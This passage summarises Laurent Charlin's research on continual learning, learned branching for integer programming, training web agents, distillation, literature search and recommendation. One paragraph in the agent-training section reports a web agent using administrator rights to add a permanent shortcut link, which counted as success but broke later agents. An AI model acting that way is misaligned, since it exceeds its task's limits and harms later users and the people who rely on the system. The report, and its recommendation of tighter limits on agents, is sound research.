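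A common remedy is replay. The program keeps a small memory of old examples and mixes some of them into each new batch. It usually picks them at random, which wastes effort on examples that the new data doesn't threaten. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, propose replaying the examples that the new batch is about to damage most. Their method, MIR, repeats these steps for every batch:

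1. Calculate the parameters the network would have after training on the new batch alone, $\theta^v = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the network's error on that batch and $\alpha$ is the step size.
2. Draw some candidates from memory at random (50 in the main tests).
3. For each candidate $x$ with correct label $y$, calculate how much its error, or loss $\ell$, would rise: $s(x) = \ell(f_{\theta^v}(x), y) - \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$.
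4. Go back to the original parameters and train on the new batch together with the candidates whose loss would rise most.

Suppose the network is learning to recognize handwritten 9s, and its memory holds three older digits. (The numbers are invented.)

| Stored digit | Loss now | Loss after simulated update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

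If there is room to replay one digit, MIR picks the 4, which is easy to mistake for a 9. The network currently does worst on the 0, but training on the new batch would slightly improve its performance on that digit, so replaying the 0 wouldn't prevent any forgetting.

Rahaf Aljundi had the original idea. Lucas Caccia wrote the code for the replay experiments, and Massimo Caccia, whose PhD Charlin supervised, ran the experiments that used old examples generated by a second network instead of stored ones. Eugene Belilovsky helped design the method, and Charlin, Min Lin and Tinne Tuytelaars gave guidance.

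One of the main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The network learned two classes at a time, saw each new picture once, and at the end had to choose among all ten classes. Without replay it got 18.4% right. With 100 stored pictures per class, random replay raised this to 41.3% and MIR to 47.6%. A network that saw the same pictures once in random order, an order that causes little forgetting, got 60.8%. MIR closed about a third of the gap between random replay and this network.

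The extra computation MIR needs for its simulated update doesn't explain the gain. Random replay reached only 42.4% even with five training updates per batch instead of one.

MIR's benefit was smaller in other tests. With 20 stored pictures per class, its lead on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.3 points. On a sequence of 20 tasks, it cut forgetting (the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks) from 23.5 to 18.0 points, but final accuracy rose only from 24.7% to 25.2%, so the network must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. Generating old examples worked on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10, where the team tried storing compressed pictures instead.

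MIR became a standard method in the field, and the survey *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (2021) devotes a section to it.

### Modules and pre-trained models

Charlin wrote most of his next papers on forgetting with Oleksiy Ostapenko, whose PhD at Mila he supervised. One approach was to divide the network into modules and stop changing the old ones. Mitacs, which supports research partnerships with companies, lists a project on this by Charlin and Massimo Caccia with the Montreal company Element AI.

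It is hard to determine which modules to use for a given input. Earlier methods needed someone to specify the task. In *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) give each module a small component that estimates whether an input resembles the module's training data. The network weights the modules by these estimates and adds a new one when the input resembles none of their training data. This method did as well as or better than existing methods on short sequences of tasks. On sequences of 30 and 100 tasks, it was less accurate than a method that was given the task, because choosing modules gets harder as their number grows.

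Large pre-trained models can reduce the computation needed for continual learning. In *Continual Learning with Foundation Models*, Ostapenko, Lesort and colleagues (2022) took image models already trained on huge datasets and kept their parameters fixed. They used these models to turn each picture into a list of numbers and trained only a small classifier on the lists, replaying stored lists instead of stored pictures, a method called latent replay. Retraining the whole model took almost 100 times as much computation, and on average it helped substantially only with pictures unlike those from pre-training, such as fine distinctions between aircraft. On every dataset they tested, at least one fixed model did about as well as the best retrained one, or better.

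These results suggest that the choice of pre-trained model matters at least as much as the method for preventing forgetting. They also make MIR less relevant today, since it was tested on networks trained from scratch. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024), listed in ML Anthology under Ostapenko, Charlin and five others, applies modules to language models. It builds a library of small add-ons for different tasks and selects among them for each input. But an abstract listed by Mila describes large pre-trained models as "fundamentally limited" in accumulating experience, and Charlin returned to the problem in a 2026 paper on modular memory.

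### Learning where to branch

Charlin's best-known work on optimization is with Maxime Gasse, Didier Chételat and Andrea Lodi, then at Polytechnique Montréal, and Nicola Ferroni of the University of Bologna. It concerns problems in which some of the variables must be whole numbers:

$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b, \quad \text{some } x_i \text{ whole}$$

A company choosing which warehouses to open, for example, needs a whole-number solution because it can't open part of a warehouse. For most such problems, unlike the assignment problem in the Toronto Paper Matching System, a method that allows fractions isn't guaranteed to produce one.

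The standard exact method is branch and bound. The solver first allows fractions, which makes the problem much easier. If the answer is to open 0.4 of warehouse A, the solver splits the problem into one version with A closed and another with A open, and repeats this for other variables. If the best complete plan so far costs 100, and the version with A closed costs at least 105 even with fractions allowed, the solver can discard that whole branch because no plan with A closed can be the best one.

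The order of the splits can greatly affect the amount of work. For each candidate variable, a rule called strong branching solves both resulting problems with fractions allowed, then picks the variable that improves the bounds most. It makes excellent choices but is very slow. In one test on medium-sized problems, it needed only 171 subproblems but took 411 seconds. The default rule of SCIP, a leading open-source solver, needed 1,741 subproblems but took 60 seconds.

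Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict which variable strong branching would choose. For each type of problem, they recorded 100,000 strong branching decisions on small examples and trained the network to give the chosen variable a high probability. The network represents the problem as a graph, with a node for every variable and constraint and a link wherever a variable appears in a constraint. It passes information from the variables to the constraints and back, then scores each variable. The same network can therefore handle problems of any size.

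The solution stays exact because the network only chooses which variable to split on. Every whole-number solution falls on one side of each split, and the solver still discards a branch only when the bounds prove that it can't contain a better solution. A bad choice of variable slows the solver but can't make the final answer wrong. If the solver runs out of time, it can still report how far its best solution could be from the optimum.

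The team tested the network on problems larger than those it had trained on, with a one-hour limit. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Problem | SCIP, medium | Network, medium | SCIP, hard | Network, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 60 | 42 | 1,677 | 1,490 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 17 | 10 | 136 | 114 |
| Facility location | 156 | 121 | 632 | 563 |
| Maximum independent set | 111 | 193 | 2,046 | 2,024 |

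The network was clearly faster on the first three types. Its advantage on auctions shrank from 41% on medium problems to 16% on hard ones. It fell further in early experiments with still larger problems, but training on larger examples seemed to fix this. The near tie on the hardest independent-set problems is misleading because unsolved problems count as one hour, and SCIP solved 42 out of 100 while the network solved 29.

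All the problems were artificial, and the team switched off some of SCIP's features, so these times don't show how much a company would save. The approach makes most sense for users who solve similar problems every day, such as factories planning production, because the network must be trained separately for each type of problem. A bigger network made slightly better choices but took longer over each one and was slower overall.

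*ML4CO* (2021) credits the 2019 paper with the first learned branching rule to beat a solver with its other main techniques turned on. Later researchers made training practical on larger problems, used information from the whole search tree, and replaced the network with a smaller, faster one after the first split. *ML4CO* found that the 2019 design could still match the best methods with careful tuning and suitable training data.

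Charlin used similar ideas in two other projects. *Learning To Cut By Looking Ahead* (2022), written with Max Paulus, Giulia Zarpellon, Andreas Krause and Chris Maddison, applies imitation to cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions. It trains a model to copy a slow rule that measures how much each cut would improve the bound. In *IG-RL* (2020), Devailly, Larocque and Charlin trained a graph network by trial and error to control traffic signals on road networks that were not in its training data. It outperformed the methods they compared it with in a simulation of Manhattan's 3,971 signals.

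## Research on language models since 2025

Since 2025, much of Charlin's research has been on language models, and several of the papers are about agents, which are language models that act over many steps to complete a task. A web agent, for example, reads a text version of a web page and writes a command to, say, click a button or fill in a field. Software carries out the command, the agent reads the resulting page, and this repeats until the task ends. An early mistake can ruin all the later steps, and the agent may get no sign of this until the end.

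### Training web agents

An organization may want to run its own small model to save money or keep data private, but small models are poor web agents without extra training. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied how to split a computing budget between two kinds of training. They mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using the larger Llama 3.3 70B as its teacher.

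In the imitation stage, the teacher attempts the tasks and the researchers keep only its successes. The student then trains to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and commands. This gives the student good examples, but running the teacher takes a lot of compute, and the team also counted the compute used in the teacher's failed attempts.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the student attempts the tasks itself and gets a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The training method compares the reward $r_i$ for each attempt with the rewards for other attempts at the same task:

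$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the commands in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in four succeeds, its $A_i is about 1.7 and that of each failure is about −0.6. If all four fail, none is better than average and the student learns nothing from them. Imitation helps by getting the student to the point where some attempts succeed.

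The team used two benchmarks: MiniWoB++, with 30 short web tasks, and WorkArena, with 33 longer office tasks. The table gives success rates, in percent, on tasks the student had not trained on.

| Model | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5 | 11.5 |
| Imitation only | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 63.3 | 28.8 |
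| Teacher | 61.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3 | 55.7 |

On MiniWoB++, performance with imitation alone peaked after about 11 exaFLOPs of computing (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Imitation followed by reinforcement learning matched that peak with about 6 exaFLOPs, or 55% as much. Switching to reinforcement learning early, but not immediately, worked best.

The evidence for the combination is weaker on WorkArena. Its lead over imitation on new tasks could be due to chance, though its lead on new versions of the training tasks was clearer, at 35.4% to 28.4%. The agents never solved 14 of the 33 tasks, probably because the teacher often failed at them too and the student had no successes to learn from. The combination nearly matched GPT-4o on MiniWoB++, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model, far behind the best models available in late 2026.

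Results like these can depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and a comparison is unfair if one method gets better settings than another. The team sampled 1,370 configurations of ten settings. Repeating every run several times would have taken too much computation, so they used bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples from the finished runs, allowing repeats, and noted which settings the best run in each sample used. A value that appeared in most of these best runs was probably a good choice rather than a lucky one. The analysis found, for example, that concentrating on tasks of medium difficulty helped a student that had skipped imitation but hurt one that had already imitated the teacher. Bootstrapping can't evaluate settings that nobody tried, and the team accepts that a wider search could change its conclusions.

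Some agents also found shortcuts. One WorkArena task was to order hardware through a catalogue. The agent used its administrator rights to add a direct link to the order form on its home page. This counted as a success, but the change stayed in place and caused later agents to fail. Vattikonda and colleagues recommend tighter limits on what agents can permanently change.

### Learning without the teacher's reasoning

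Training a model to imitate a stronger one works less well when the stronger model's reasoning is missing, and some companies show only a summary of their models' reasoning. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a small model using only a stronger model's actions.

In their main method, π-Distill, one small model serves as both teacher and student. The student's prompt contains only the task, while the teacher's also includes information from a successful attempt by the stronger model, DeepSeek V3.1. This information can be the full list of tool calls (commands to outside software), only the tools' names, or a hint that the small model generated from the attempt.

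Suppose a customer wants to return a parcel. The teacher might see that DeepSeek looked up the customer's email address, then the order, and then issued a refund. The teacher still has to produce its own reasoning for each step, and the student can learn from that reasoning because it isn't hidden.

The two roles share all their parameters and train at the same time:

$$J = \alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) J_{\text{student}}, \qquad J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

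Here $R$ is the task reward, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the teacher's behaviour, $\pi_T$, is from the student's, $\pi_S$. The penalty discourages the teacher from doing things the student would be unlikely to do, such as entering an order number that the customer never gave. $J_{\text{student}}$ trains the student to reproduce the teacher's rewarded attempts without the extra information. The weight $\alpha$ divides the training between the two roles, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

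Training the teacher first and the student afterwards did worse in early experiments. The small models also weren't good at using the extra information at first, so the teacher had to learn to use it.

The paper also tests on-policy self-distillation, in which the student makes the attempts and is penalized for departing from what the teacher would have done. Other groups published the same idea at about the same time.

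The researchers compared both methods against reinforcement learning alone and against imitation with and without DeepSeek's reasoning. They could include the reasoning because DeepSeek doesn't hide it. These are the success rates, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on planning trips and serving a shop's customers.

| Training | Travel | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
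| Reinforcement learning only | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitation without reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Imitation with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, equal weights | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 itself | 45.0 | 51.3 |

π-Distill clearly beat the methods that lacked DeepSeek's reasoning. Its lead over imitation with the reasoning was 8 to 12 points on travel, depending on $\alpha$, but no more than 2 points in the shop, which is within the variation between runs. With a 4-billion-parameter model, imitation with the reasoning still did best on a separate set of search tasks. The team tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that hiding a model's reasoning gives only limited protection against others copying its skills.

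Emiliano Penaloza proposed the idea and led the project. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Charlin advised on its framing and wrote a substantial part of the introduction.

### Searching the literature

Charlin, who had earlier worked on matching papers with reviewers, has also worked on matching papers with other papers. *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024), which he and Christopher Pal wrote with six others, used language models to search for related work and then write it up. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), Sahu, Charlin and Pal improved the search and questioned the usual way of evaluating it.

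Their system takes the text of a paper and looks for work that the paper should cite. A language model writes search queries for three scholarly databases. The system then collects the references of the papers it finds, then the references of those, for up to three rounds, and ranks all the papers by relevance. One ranking method compares numerical representations of the texts, another has a language model argue for and against citing each candidate, and a third averages the two.

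The test used 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and measured recall, the share of a paper's actual references that a system finds. Ordinary database search stayed below 20%. The new system exceeded 80%, but only by retrieving about 10,000 candidates per paper, more than anyone would read. Its best ranking had a recall of 51.9% in the first 1,000 results and 9.6% in the first 20. Two existing research tools reached 27.8% and 31.0% in the first 1,000, but they received only the abstract, while the new system's rankers used the full text.

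The recall figure may also be too high because the published algorithm does not remove the original paper from the search results before following references. If the search finds that paper, the algorithm can then follow its reference list to the answers. The team instructed the ranking model to give a duplicate of the original a score of 0, so they evidently expected it to turn up sometimes. They may have excluded it elsewhere in their code.

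The team then had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade each reference's relevance from 0 to 5. It gave at least a 3 to 51.4% of the references that human authors had chosen, compared with 86.0% and 87.8% of those in equally long lists from the two best AI rankers.

These grades are decent evidence that the AI lists stay closer to the paper's topic, but they don't show that the lists are better. The judge was given only each candidate's title and abstract, and was told to grade overlap in subject and methods. It gave low scores to Adam, a standard training algorithm, and to PyTorch, software that many of these researchers use, although authors should cite such tools if they used them. The best rankers also had an advantage because they compared the same texts as the judge and used much the same kind of similarity. The ranker that only argued for and against each paper averaged 45.6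 out of 100, below the human lists' average of 51.2.

Sahu and colleagues accept much of this. They say the grades cover one aspect of citation quality and recommend reporting them alongside recall and other measures. They also acknowledge that they used a single judge and didn't check it against human ratings. Charlin's 2016 paper on chatbots had called for this check on every new task. They still call it hard to defend that nearly half of human references score low, a stronger claim than an unchecked judge can support.

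They also found that 5.1% of human references shared an author with the citing paper, compared with about 2% for the best rankers. The paper calls this citing direct collaborators, but under its definition at least one author is citing their own work. These self-citations can't explain the gap in relevance, because the judge graded them slightly higher than other human references.

### Recommendations from an editable profile

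The recommendation models that Charlin built with Blei represent each user as a list of numbers, which the user can't read or correct. A written profile could let people fix mistakes, protect their privacy or ask for things they have never tried, according to *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024). Charlin and Penaloza worked on such profiles in TEARS (2025), which generated them from text such as film titles and descriptions.

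In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), one model describes each product photo, film trailer or song in words, and another combines the descriptions of everything a user has chosen into a short profile. A text encoder then turns the profile into numbers that a standard recommender can use. If the user adds a line about liking westerns, the numbers and the recommendations change. Writing a profile takes 10 to 13 seconds, after which recommending takes a small fraction of a second.

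The profile loses some detail. The best version scored 4% below the best standard model on films, 18% below on clothes and 27% below on songs, on a measure that rewards ranking the right items near the top. The paper's claim that the method doesn't significantly reduce performance seems fair for films but not for songs. The method beat TEARS on all three.

To test profile edits, the team had a language model add or remove one attribute at a time, such as a genre or colour, and counted how many of the top 20 recommendations had it. The counts generally rose or fell as intended, though they changed less for drama, which was a label on half the films. Stating that a user dislikes a genre worked consistently only after the team trained the system on profiles that included dislikes. No real users took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would edit their profiles or how well the system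 handles vague or contradictory edits.

### The case for modular memory

An agent that works for months also has to remember what it learns. In *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that neither of the usual methods is enough. Updating the model's parameters risks catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the parameters fixed and putting notes in the prompt avoids this, but long prompts take a lot of computation, models use them less reliably, and the model's underlying skills never improve.

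The paper proposes combining the two methods in a system with three parts. A core model holds general knowledge and skills, a small working memory holds what the current task needs, and a long-term memory keeps facts and experiences. After each task, the system selects what to store. Occasionally, when idle, it replays stored experiences to train the core model, then compresses or deletes some of them. A support agent might look up a customer's preferences in long-term memory but gradually build a general skill, such as diagnosing faults, into its parameters.

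The alternative that seems hardest to rule out is keeping the model fixed and giving it a longer prompt and better search over its notes. Dorovatas and colleagues reply that this uses too many resources, copes badly with irrelevant notes and has no way to forget selectively. These are partly engineering problems that better models and search tools could reduce. Their own proposal still has to update the model's parameters without causing forgetting. Making updates rarer should help, but the paper has no experiment to show that it helps enough. The case for the proposal is strongest for skills that are hard to write down, since notes can't easily replace practice.

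The paper came out of a research seminar and has 24 authors, including Aljundi, Tuytelaars and Lucas Caccia, who worked with Charlin on replay in 2019. It lists Charlin alphabetically, so his share of the work is unclear.

### Students and partners

Penaloza is one of Charlin's doctoral students at the Université de Montréal and a visiting researcher at the software company ServiceNow, according to ServiceNow AI Research's page *Emiliano Penaloza*. Charlin's current Mila page lists seven doctoral students, three master's students and a postdoctoral researcher, without naming them. Three of the doctoral students have another principal supervisor. Two of these, at Concordia and Laval, are probably Fırat Öncel and Jihoon Jeong, who are listed first and second on the 2026 recommendation paper. Gaurav Sahu, who led the literature-search study, gives Mila and HEC Montréal as affiliations.

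ServiceNow is the main industry partner in this work. Its researchers created WorkArena, and three of them, Massimo Caccia, Alexandre Lacoste and Nicolas Gontier, co-wrote both papers on training agents. Caccia is a former doctoral student of Charlin's, and Lacoste has published with Charlin since 2020. Pal, who works at both Polytechnique Montréal and ServiceNow, has written with Charlin since at least 2018, when they introduced the ReDial conversations about films. The two also worked on AInstein, which tests whether language models can work out known scientific ideas from descriptions that leave out the technical terms.

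### Papers added since September 2026

Three more papers, all undated, have appeared on Charlin's Mila page since September 2026. One studies how well language models judge their own answers. Using more computation makes these judgments less random but reduces consistent errors only up to a point. The paper's method, Scorpio, has the model score several answers together and improves accuracy in choosing among finished answers by up to 7 percentage points. If the same limit applies to judging other people's work, rerunning the judge in the literature-search study wouldn't remove a bias against citations of software.

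*KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which Charlin co-wrote with both Caccias, is about agents whose history is too long for the computer's memory. The usual remedy is to shorten the history and have the model process it again. KV-streams keeps the model's earlier internal calculations instead, which made training 2.6 to 5 times as fast.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* returns to the subject of Charlin's doctorate, choosing which data to label. The new problem is that the data may change once a model is in use, as when a system for diagnosing skin cancer is used in another country. The method uses records of how each example was collected to choose examples from different groups, and it improved accuracy across those groups.
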